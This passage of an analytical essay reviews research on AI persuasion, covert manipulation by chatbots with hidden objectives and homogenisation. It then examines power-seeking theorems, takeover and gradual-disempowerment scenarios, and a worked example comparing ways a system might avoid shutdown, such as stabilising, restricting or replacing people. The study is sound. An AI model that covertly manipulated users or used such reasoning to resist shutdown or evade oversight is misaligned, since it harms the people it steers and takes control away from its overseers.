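Persuasion experiments have involved far more people. The largest, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers told the models which side to argue for. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement, before and after the conversation, and a control group had no such conversation. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points on average, and those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6.

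The researchers also tried a method close to the one used in the simple games. They trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change someone's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. This added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of openly available models, but only about 0.6 points to that of leading commercial models, which were already good at persuasion.

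Personal data helped even less. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and trained others on these together with nine facts such as age, gender and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average across all the methods, and no method in any of the experiments added more than one point. Other researchers have found larger gains. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Sandra Matz and colleagues in which messages fitted to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than generic ones. It suggests that the results may differ partly because the studies personalised in different ways. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) also describes mixed results, including an experiment in which GPT-4 outdid human debaters when it was given its opponent's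 demographics.

A short list of facts describes a person poorly. In the simulations of individual Americans, demographics barely improved predictions of someone's answers, while a two-hour interview improved them a lot. A chatbot with a year of someone's conversations might therefore gain more from personal data than these experiments suggest. Akbulut and colleagues took a modest step towards testing this in *Tailored to you*. They had 992 people ask a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot had a summary of the earlier conversations, another's had a profile from a long questionnaire, and a third's had no information about them. How close people felt to the chatbot, and how competent and useful they found it, changed mainly because they kept using it and much less because of the information it had. Personalisation did make some difference to how readily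 they shared information and sought advice.

If a generic argument works nearly as well as a tailored one, a system can influence people without understanding them individually. That makes influence easier, but also less dependent on modelling people. A popular chatbot could then push all its users in the same direction with much the same arguments.

Chatbots can now persuade better than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with several kinds of human persuader, with bonuses for those who did best. AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters, including world champions, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. When the researchers limited it to short messages at human speed, it was no better than debaters they had coached. Its advantage seems to come from how much it writes,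 since the unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones.

AI can also change what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that conversations with AI increased the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. But across its experiments, it found no sign that the conversations that changed opinions most also changed behaviour most. Changing people's minds may therefore not be enough for a system that is rewarded for what they do.

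Most of the effect on opinions fades. About 40% of it remained after a month in the 2025 experiments, which tested this for GPT-4o. In the comparison with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again several months later:

| Outcome | Soon after the conversation | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions after talking to AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
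| Opinions after talking to a person | 7.3 points | 0.4 points after 5 to 10 months, too small to distinguish from zero |
| Donations after talking to AI, out of a £1 bonus | 21 pence more than the control group | No detectable effect after about 4.5 months |

This was a single conversation of about 14 minutes. It left most people close to where they started, so it can't have made them much more predictable in the long run. But people can talk to a chatbot every day, and repeating the conversation might keep the effect going, or people might tire of it.

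Even the strongest persuasion need not make behaviour easier to predict. As with clicks, raising someone's chance of signing a petition makes the outcome harder to predict as long as that chance stays below one half.

One result suggests that AI can bring people's opinions closer together. AI's advantage over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people who initially agreed fairly little with the statement and 3.7 points among those who agreed fairly strongly. So the gap between two such people would be 5 points smaller after talking to AI than after talking to human persuaders. This may be partly because people who already agree have less room to agree more. The narrowing also depends on everybody hearing the same side, and rival campaigns using equally good chatbots could pull people apart.

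### Chatbots with hidden objectives

Participants in the persuasion experiments could usually tell which side the chatbot was on. Manipulation is covert influence that serves the influencer's objective and bypasses the person's own judgement, so testing for it requires a chatbot whose objective is hidden from participants.

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 233 people to make hypothetical choices about purchases or emotional problems. Each choice had one good option and three harmful ones. People rated the options, discussed them with one of three chatbots and rated them again. The first chatbot tried to help, the second had a hidden aim of promoting a harmful option, and the third had the same hidden aim plus a list of psychological tactics.

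In the financial problems, about 60% of the choices made with either manipulative chatbot shifted to a harmful option. For the helpful chatbot, the paper gives 28% in one place and 36% in another. In the emotional problems, the figure was about 42% with the manipulative chatbots and 13% with the helpful one. The list of tactics made almost no difference to how often people switched. Nobody could lose money or damage a real relationship, so people may have taken the chatbots' advice more readily than they would in life.

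In the financial problems, 13% of participants whose chatbot had only a hidden aim mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 29% of those whose chatbot also had the tactics and none of those with the helpful chatbot. So the tactics seem to have made the manipulation easier to notice without making it work more often. Still, more than three quarters of the people who talked to a manipulative chatbot found it helpful.

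AI developers have begun to run similar tests on their own products. Google DeepMind included one in the safety documents for Gemini 3 Pro in 2025 and published the full study in 2026. The study, by Akbulut and colleagues, tested the model on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. One version of the model had a covert goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Another had the same goal but was told not to deceive anyone. A control group read one-sided information cards instead of talking to the model.

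| Subject | Effect on beliefs, compared with the cards | Effect on actions, compared with the cards |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions changed more beliefs | More people agreed to sign a petition, with no clear effect on donations |
| Investment | Both versions changed more beliefs | More people staked part of a bonus, with no clear effect on seeking professional advice |
| Food supplements | The version with manipulative tactics reversed more opinions, but the other one strengthened fewer | No clear effect |

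The results for health suggest that a persuasive system may not be persuasive about everything. Results in India also differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. A system that had learned to influence Americans' investment choices might do badly at influencing which supplement Indians choose.

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the first version's replies contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8% of the second's, yet the two were about equally effective. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for everyday advice. In that study, 1,035 people talked to GPT-4o about questions such as whether to start investing. Some conversations had a hidden purpose, either harmful, such as selling something, or benign. Existing methods for spotting manipulative language did not predict how far people's beliefs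 moved. A company that checked its chatbot only for guilt trips and false urgency could fail to notice it steering people with a friendly, selective account of the facts.

Shen and colleagues also asked leading language models to predict how much each person's belief would change. The predictions correlated with the actual changes at roughly 0.3 to 0.5, which means they accounted for about 9% to 25% of the variation. A chatbot planning how to influence a particular person would therefore have rather poor forecasts. It could still learn which tactics work by trial and error, as the models with simulated users did, over millions of conversations.

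People resist a chatbot's manipulation much better when it is pointed out to them. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. Some of them saw labels on manipulative passages as they appeared, with explanations of what the chatbot might be after, and their beliefs shifted 78% less towards its objective. In an earlier trial with 12 people, the chatbot was often so pushy that they recognised what it was doing without help, so the researchers made it subtler for the main experiment. A company that had given its chatbot a hidden objective would be unlikely to provide such labels, so they would probably have to come from somebody else.

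In these experiments, people moved towards a target, often without realising it. Someone who follows such a chatbot, like the diner who orders whatever the waiter recommends, is easy to direct but may be no less changeable. The researchers also supplied the objectives in their instructions, so the experiments show what a system with such a goal could do to people, but not whether training would produce that goal.

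### Whether people who use AI become more alike

AI systems can make people's choices, opinions or writing more alike, an effect called homogenisation, without having any goal concerning people. For example, if a thousand café owners each ask the same chatbot to suggest a name for their café, many will get similar suggestions.

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked nearly 300 people to each write a very short story and let some of them get ideas from GPT-4 first. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as better and more creative on average, with the largest gains among less creative writers, but those stories were also more alike. Each writer had a good reason to use the ideas, and the loss of variety appeared only when the researchers compared different writers' stories.

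The kind of training matters too. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2024), Vishakh Padmakumar and He He compared essays that people wrote with GPT-3, with InstructGPT or without AI. OpenAI had trained InstructGPT, but not the study's version of GPT-3, on human feedback. Only InstructGPT made different people's essays more alike, mainly because the passages it contributed were less varied. The passages that people wrote themselves were as diverse as those written without AI, so the experiment gave no sign that the people themselves had become more alike.

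*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) gives a reason training on feedback might have this effect. Developers usually combine many people's ratings into a single reward. If 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with caveats, the model learns to be direct with everyone. The disagreement disappears from the training signal, and users everywhere get answers designed for an average person who may not exist.

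Gârbacea proposes training models on individual preferences instead. This would probably preserve more of the differences between people, but could make each person's own behaviour less varied by giving them more of what they already like. She acknowledges that personalisation carries such risks, including filter bubbles and locked-in values.

Opinions can shift in the same way as writing. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had 1,506 people write a post about whether social media is good for society (*Co-writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, 2023). Some had a writing assistant that favoured one side, which affected both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. The bias was deliberate, but a popular assistant with an accidental bias could push millions of people the same way. If those people were evenly split at first, their opinions would become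 less varied as they moved towards the side it favoured.

The most important question for the argument about predictability is whether people remain more alike after they stop using AI. If they don't, AI makes them more regular only while they use it. Qinghan Liu and colleagues tested this in *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024). Over a week, 61 students did creative tasks, some with ChatGPT and some without. Those who used it were more creative while they had it, but their performance returned to its earlier level when they worked without it, both at the end of the week and about a month later. Their ideas still stayed more alike than those of the students who had worked without it throughout.

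This is the best sign so far that AI use can leave people themselves less varied. But it comes from one small group doing creative exercises, and the effects of persuasion mostly wear off over a similar or somewhat longer period. The students' ideas were more similar to each other's, but that doesn't mean each student was easier to predict. Someone who knew what ChatGPT tends to suggest might have guessed their ideas more often, but the study didn't test that.

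Homogenisation is better evidence for the warning by Russell and others that AI could make people more predictable than for their claim that AI systems would have an incentive to do so. Nobody rewarded these models for making people alike. They gave similar help to many people, who used it. If this is how people become more predictable, removing a system's incentive to influence its users would not prevent it. Using a wider variety of models, or models that give more varied answers, might help more.

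## Whether a far more capable system would want people to be predictable

A social media feed that misjudges a reader loses one click and can try again with the next article. A system carrying out a plan over many years could lose much more if people used the off switch that Russell discusses. This would give a very capable system a reason to take people's behaviour into account even if its goal, such as finding mathematical proofs, had nothing to do with them, because people could still unplug the computer it runs on.

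*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) gives two reasons why a system might seek power over people. Their work could help it reach its goals, and if free to act, they might shut it down or build a rival. People can also upset a plan without meaning to, for example by electing a government that changes a law the plan relied on. The longer a plan runs, the more likely people are to disrupt it. If they have a 2% chance of stopping it each year, they have an 18% chance over 10 years and a 64% chance over 50.

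The system needs people not to interfere, which is different from needing them to be predictable, since someone who will certainly switch it off tomorrow is predictable but still interferes.

Predictability also helps because the system can plan around whatever it foresees. If inspectors come every Monday, it can wait until Tuesday to do things they would object to. It can't do this if they come on a random day each week. The system could therefore gain from making people more predictable even if they interfered just as often.

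### Instrumental convergence

This reasoning is an example of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would pursue some of the same means. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it. Bostrom's list of such means consists of survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Making people predictable is not on the list, but it would be one way to protect the things that are. Even if the thesis is true, the system might have better ways to protect them.

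Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) stated part of the thesis mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They used the standard model of reinforcement learning, kept the world fixed, varied the reward and asked what the best policy would usually do.

Suppose an agent can go left, where somebody switches it off for good, or right, where it can settle in either of two rooms. It maximizes its average reward over the long run, so only its final state matters. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three final states. The switched-off state gets the highest reward in two of them, and going right is best in the other four. With a thousand rooms instead of two, the switched-off state would be best in only 1 of every 1,001 assignments.

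Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. If one set of final states contains a copy of another, at least as many ways of assigning rewards favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. In Pac-Man, for example, avoiding an early death is best under most ways of assigning rewards, including ones unrelated to the game's score.

The paper defines an agent's power in a given state as, roughly, the average reward it could get from there across many possible goals. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one final state can expect 1/2, while an agent that can choose between two can expect 2/3, and among three, 3/4. More options usually mean more power, and the best policies tend to keep options open. This isn't true by definition, because the paper includes a small example in which the more powerful position is the best choice for only a third of goals.

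Turner and colleagues conclude that agents of this kind would generally prevent people from deactivating them, if they physically could. But they caution that they have not proved superintelligent systems will seek power. Their agents follow the best policy in a finite, fully observable world, while real training rarely finds the best policy. Developers also choose rewards with some care, so counting every possible reward equally may be a poor guide to the systems they build.

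The theorems concern the agent's own options, which is the more important gap for the argument about predictability. Turner and colleagues say they don't yet understand formally when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others. An agent could avoid shutdown by persuading people, by hiding from them or by being so useful that nobody wants to switch it off, and the theorems don't imply that it would choose one of these over the others. The theorems' conditions are also harder to meet in a world with irregular randomness, which any world with people in it presumably has.

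### Acts that leave less to chance

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks which acts she is more likely to choose. He finds that she tends to favour acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve her desires and acts that give her more choices later.

The bias against chance comes from how Sia compares acts. She values an act by averaging how much she wants each possible outcome, weighted by its probability. An act with many possible outcomes usually includes some she likes and some she dislikes, so its value tends to fall somewhere in the middle. An act with one certain outcome is worth as much as that outcome, which could be excellent or terrible. Sia picks the best act available, and acts with more extreme values are more likely to be the best.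 They are also more likely to be the worst, but that doesn't affect her choice.

If her desire for each outcome follows the same bell curve, with standard deviation σ, then the spread in an act's value is

σ × √(*p*₁² + *p*₂² + …)

where the *p*s are the probabilities of the outcomes. The square root is 1 for a certain outcome, 0.71 for two equally likely outcomes and 0.5 for four. If people will do one thing with 80% probability and another with 20%, it is 0.82, and if the probabilities are 98% and 2%, it is 0.98. An act that made people that much steadier would therefore be somewhat more likely to be Sia's favourite, if nothing else about it were uncertain.

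The effect can be small. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, Sia has about a 38% probability of choosing the act that leaves least to chance, compared with 29% for the one that leaves most. With only two acts, the bias disappears and both are equally likely. Gallow also points out that an act can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. People who pick a number between one and a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but they are still very unlikely to choose it.

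He doubts that this bias would lead Sia to get rid of humanity. A world without people might not be more predictable, and the result of trying to remove them would depend on how they responded, which could leave a great deal to chance. The result of trying to make people predictable would also depend on their response. Sia would have to account for the uncertainty about whether they would notice, object or change in some unexpected way, as well as how predictable they would be if she succeeded.

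Gallow distinguishes the claim that something would be useful to have from the claim that it is rational to pursue it. Bostrom conflates the two. Being a billionaire would help Gallow reach his goals, but he isn't trying to become one because of the time it would take and the chance of failure. Thorstad draws the same distinction in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Similarly, predictable people might be useful to almost any agent, but making people predictable might still not be worth the effort.

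Other philosophers question the thesis more deeply. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the thesis needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and doubts that two existing accounts can support the conclusions about danger. Gallow considers desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. An agent that wanted to preserve its desires would have a reason to resist people who might retrain it. But Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

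These replies make it much harder to infer catastrophe from intelligence alone. They matter less for a system whose goals are partly known. If a company trains a system to run a long project and the system ends up caring about the project, it would lose something if people stopped it, and we can see this without averaging over random desires. Whether it would respond to that risk by making people more predictable depends on its other options.

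### Comparing the alternatives

Suppose a system has a plan worth 100 to it, and people have a 20% chance of stopping the plan. If it does nothing, the plan is worth 80 on average. It could learn to predict people better and so work around anyone who might intervene. If this halves the risk but uses resources worth 1, the plan is worth 90 − 1 = 89 on average.

It could instead stabilise people, which means influencing them until they reliably leave the plan alone. If that cuts the risk to 2% but the effort takes 15 off the plan's value, the plan is worth 98 − 15 = 83, and improving prediction is the better choice. If the effort takes off only 3, the plan is worth 95, and stabilising people is better. The two are equally good if it takes off 9.

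The system could also restrict people, perhaps by keeping them away from a few technologies that threaten it. It could bargain with them, for instance by paying them to cooperate, or replace them so that nothing it needs depends on them. The table adds invented figures for these options.

| What the system does | Chance that people stop the plan | Cost | Value of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves people alone | 20% | 0 | 80 |
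| Predicts them better | 10% | 1 | 89 |
| Bargains with them | 5% | 5 | 90 |
| Restricts them | 4% | 10 | 86 |
| Tries to replace them, and they fight back | 15% | 10 | 75 |
| Stabilises them at high cost | 2% | 15 | 83 |
| Stabilises them at low cost | 2% | 3 | 95 |

Other figures would change the order, so even a perfectly rational system with a reason to avoid interruption might have no reason to stabilise people. Its choice depends on how much effort each option takes compared with the others, which nobody knows for a system that doesn't exist yet. The experiments on persuasion suggest that influence can be easy to start, since generic arguments work on many people, but hard to maintain, since most of the effect of a single conversation fades within months.

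The size of the goal matters too. If the plan were worth 1,000 and nothing else changed, stabilising people would give 965, after subtracting 15 for doing so, against 899 for better prediction. With these figures, stabilising people becomes the better choice once the plan is worth more than 175. Bales makes a similar distinction between narrow and broad goals. A system that only has to advise on a share purchase within the next minute has little reason to control anybody, but one that wants to make as much money as possible, without limit, might have reason to prevent even minor human interference.

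Bales also compares force with trade. Countries sometimes take what they want by war, but they often do better by trading, because war is expensive and the attacker may lose. People attacked by an AI system would probably retaliate using whatever AI they still controlled, and other systems might side with them. A system that expected this could prefer to trade for their cooperation. Some people might still lose power, as critics say happens when rich countries lend to poor ones, but the result need not be catastrophic.

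Bales argues that an AI system would benefit from controlling people only if its abilities fell within a certain range, which he calls the Goldilocks zone. A weak system can't control people, while one far more capable than people may not need their work or be threatened by their opposition, so it would gain little from controlling them. If abilities improve gradually, some system will probably pass through the zone. But any system strong enough to control humanity may already be too strong to need to.

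Better prediction isn't necessarily safe, though it may look like the harmless option in the table. It halves the risk in the example because the system gets around the people who would have stopped it. If they were right to want to stop it, they would be no better off than if it had changed their minds.

### Replacing people instead of controlling them

A system that needs predictable inputs may not need to get them from people. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrate this in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their story, as a review on Astral Codex Ten summarises it, concerns Mink, a chatbot that its makers program to maximise how much users engage with it. It then becomes superintelligent. The story has several versions:

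- Mink keeps people in cages and forces them to chat all day and say how much they enjoy it.
- Mink prefers artificial partners, so it kills everyone and talks to AI systems that it has built to be perfectly engaged and delighted.
- Strings of nonsense set off Mink's measure of engagement more strongly than conversation does, so its artificial partners send it those.
- Mink turns out to prefer angry partners to happy ones.

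The caged people are about as predictable as people can be, but people matter to Mink's goal only in that version. In the others, the goal is a certain kind of message, which Mink can produce more reliably without people. A feed whose reward counted clicks from any account could similarly create fake accounts that always click, though on a small scale.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the cages a toy example and don't expect events to be so simple. Their main point is that training can produce goals far from the ones the trainers intended, much as evolution produced people who use contraception. The argument about predictability assumes that the system would still need people once it could control them. The story exposes that assumption but, as a toy example, isn't evidence about what a real system would do.

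Replacement also requires that Mink's goal count artificial partners as well as real ones. If Mink wanted conversation with living people specifically, killing them would defeat the purpose, and the cages would make more sense. Mink would also have to be able to replace people before they could stop it. A system would probably switch from controlling people to replacing them when it no longer needed their work, close to the point where it leaves Bales's Goldilocks zone.

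A system beyond that zone could still cause a catastrophe without taking any interest in people's behaviour. Bales discusses Yudkowsky's remark that people are made of atoms that an AI could use for something else. A system with insatiable goals could take the land and energy people need to live, whether or not they were predictable. So evidence against the argument about predictability wouldn't show that powerful AI is safe.

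### Reasons to leave people as they are

Better predictors have less to gain from changing people. If better prediction took resources worth 1 and cut the risk in the example to 3%, the plan would be worth 96, slightly more than with low-effort stabilising. A very capable system would presumably predict people very well, but it would also be good at influencing them. If that reduced the resources needed for stabilising to 1, the plan would be worth 97. Greater ability lowers both the remaining risk and the resources needed for influence, and it isn't clear which would fall faster. Many things that affect whether people intervene, such as a chance conversation or an accident at a data centre, may also be unpredictable even to a superintelligence.

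Attempts to influence people can also provoke the interference they were meant to prevent. Suppose people would certainly stop the plan if they discovered the low-effort stabilising. If the chance of discovery is above about 6%, the system does better to improve its predictions instead. A valuable enough plan can justify almost any fixed amount of effort, but raising its value barely changes this limit, because the system would lose the whole plan if people discovered the stabilising. Even for an enormously valuable plan, the limit is only about 8%.

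In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) collects examples of people resisting new technology. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike for rules about AI, and other opponents have gone on hunger strike or tried to corrupt AI training data. Jedlička also cites psychological research on reactance, people's tendency to push back when they feel something threatens their freedom.

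This objection is good against open force but weaker against gradual influence that people don't notice. In one of the experiments with hidden objectives, most people who talked to a manipulative chatbot found it helpful. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine breakers' effect was often short-lived and that present protests are too small to stop AI from spreading. The prospect of resistance may therefore lead a system to use quieter methods rather than leave people alone. Over many years and billions of people, though, it would be hard to keep the chance of discovery below 8%.

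Some goals benefit from human variety. Suppose a system wants a cure for a disease and relies on 100 scientists, each with a 1% chance of finding it. If they all try different approaches, and their chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. If the system made them think alike and they all tried the same approach, the chance would be only 1%. Gallow adds that other agents tend to force Sia to make decisions, so she might face fewer choices in a future without people, which counts against removing them.

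But a system could want variety in some things and regularity in others. The scientists could each pursue a different idea and still all reliably leave the system switched on. The system would then want people to be predictable only about the things that threaten it, and the rest of their lives might be as varied as ever. A study that measured only the variety of people's choices could miss this kind of control completely. The protection would also last only as long as the system needed human scientists.

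A trained system may not maximise anything. Training often produces a policy that is just good enough, and developers might also teach a system rules about how it may treat people. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that an agent can want power without wanting it enough to destroy everyone else. States seek power but don't destroy all their competitors, perhaps because they care at least a little about the people living in them. Bales himself suspects that AI systems won't seek power insatiably.

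The worked example assumes an agent that compares every option and takes the best, and that assumption may be the best reason to doubt the step to catastrophe. An agent that stopped looking once it found a plan worth 85 might try better prediction first, get 89 and never consider changing anybody, or it might first find an easy way to stabilise people and settle for that. Companies also have commercial reasons to build systems that pursue goals effectively over long periods, and Turner and colleagues note that the whole field aims to bring learned policies closer to the best ones. How closely future systems will resemble maximisers depends on their training and can't be worked out from the theorems or the stories.

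People already make each other predictable, mostly with good results. Shops keep posted hours, and contracts let strangers rely on each other. A system trying to avoid sudden interference might be satisfied with a law that, except in emergencies, required a hearing before anyone shut it down. It could then plan with more confidence, and people would keep the power to stop it.

Rules like this are harmless mainly because people can understand them, argue about them and repeal them. A law that forbade anyone from ever switching the system off would make people just as predictable. If the system could also shape public opinion about its own legal position, people might pass that law in a formally free vote. Relying on laws and customs would take a system less effort than manipulating people, but someone has to prevent the system from writing them.

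### The pace of institutions

The worked example treats the effort needed to stabilise people as a single number. In practice, a system trying to change how billions of people behave would have to work partly through schools, employers, courts and governments. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's abilities. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years.

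If they are right, a system couldn't reorganise society as soon as it became clever enough to design the changes. Slow institutions would make people harder to stabilise and give them time to notice the attempt. Kapoor and colleagues regard institutions as a source of stability, but think they need serious reform. They want a range of defences against AI's risks, and consider resilience the most neglected. In AI Snake Oil's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor had already rejected the idea of AI as an agent that determines its own future. They expected people and organisations to keep most of the control, and controlling AI to become a growing part of people's work.

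This is a strong objection to predictions of a sudden catastrophe. It is less reassuring about influence through products people already use every day, since a chatbot's recommendations can change without a trial or a new law. The objection also assumes that the institutions would keep working for people while AI took over more of the work inside them.

### Losing control without a scheming agent

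*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this assumption could fail even if no AI system tried to gain power. On its account, economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Wages have made up about 60% of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of demand. States need taxpayers, soldiers and citizens who mostly obey the law without coercion.

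As AI becomes cheaper and better than people at more work, that need shrinks. A firm that keeps people in charge of its decisions loses business to firms that don't. Workers then earn less, so they have less influence as customers, and unions lose their leverage. Firms can use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion in favour of further automation. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Each change makes the others harder to resist, and Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end with people unable to secure even basic necessities.

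In this account, competition between firms drives the process rather than preventing it. Like the two competing lenders described earlier, many firms could together change how everyone lives, even though no single firm could alter the direction of that change.

People might become more predictable as a side effect. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to give states unprecedented influence over culture and behaviour, which could make it harder for citizens to organise. In the most extreme scenario they describe, human participation in culture becomes a form of "behavioral management" that serves whatever objectives emerge from interactions between AI systems.

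But their account also gives a reason to expect the opposite. An employer cares whether workers turn up because the work stops if they don't, so a factory that runs without workers loses nothing when people become unreliable. If the economy stopped needing people, there would be less reason to make them predictable, and also less reason to feed them. The danger would then come from indifference to people rather than from an interest in controlling them.

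Jedlička argues that Kulveit and colleagues treat people as onlookers. He says they include only feedback loops that make matters worse and leave out those that could slow the process, such as protest, political organisation and new laws. He also expects regions to diverge, because the European Union regulates markets and protects workers more than the United States does, and the Chinese government controls deployment more tightly. He therefore thinks a single worldwide slide into powerlessness is unlikely.

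He also suggests that the expectation of very powerful AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives, much as a rumour can start a run on a healthy bank. He imagines one bloc of people whose livelihoods depend on AI and another who have lost their jobs or independence to it. If he is right, the spread of AI could make people much harder to predict, at least for a time, and a system that relied on models of their earlier behaviour would do badly.

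Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but argue that the pressures on the economy, culture and the state reinforce each other, and that those who hold out lose to those who don't. This is plausible for a single firm or a small country, but less so for a large electorate that can change the rules for everyone at once. But by their account, people can resist largely because others need their work, taxes and cooperation. Strikes and votes would therefore be most effective early on, before AI had replaced much of that work.
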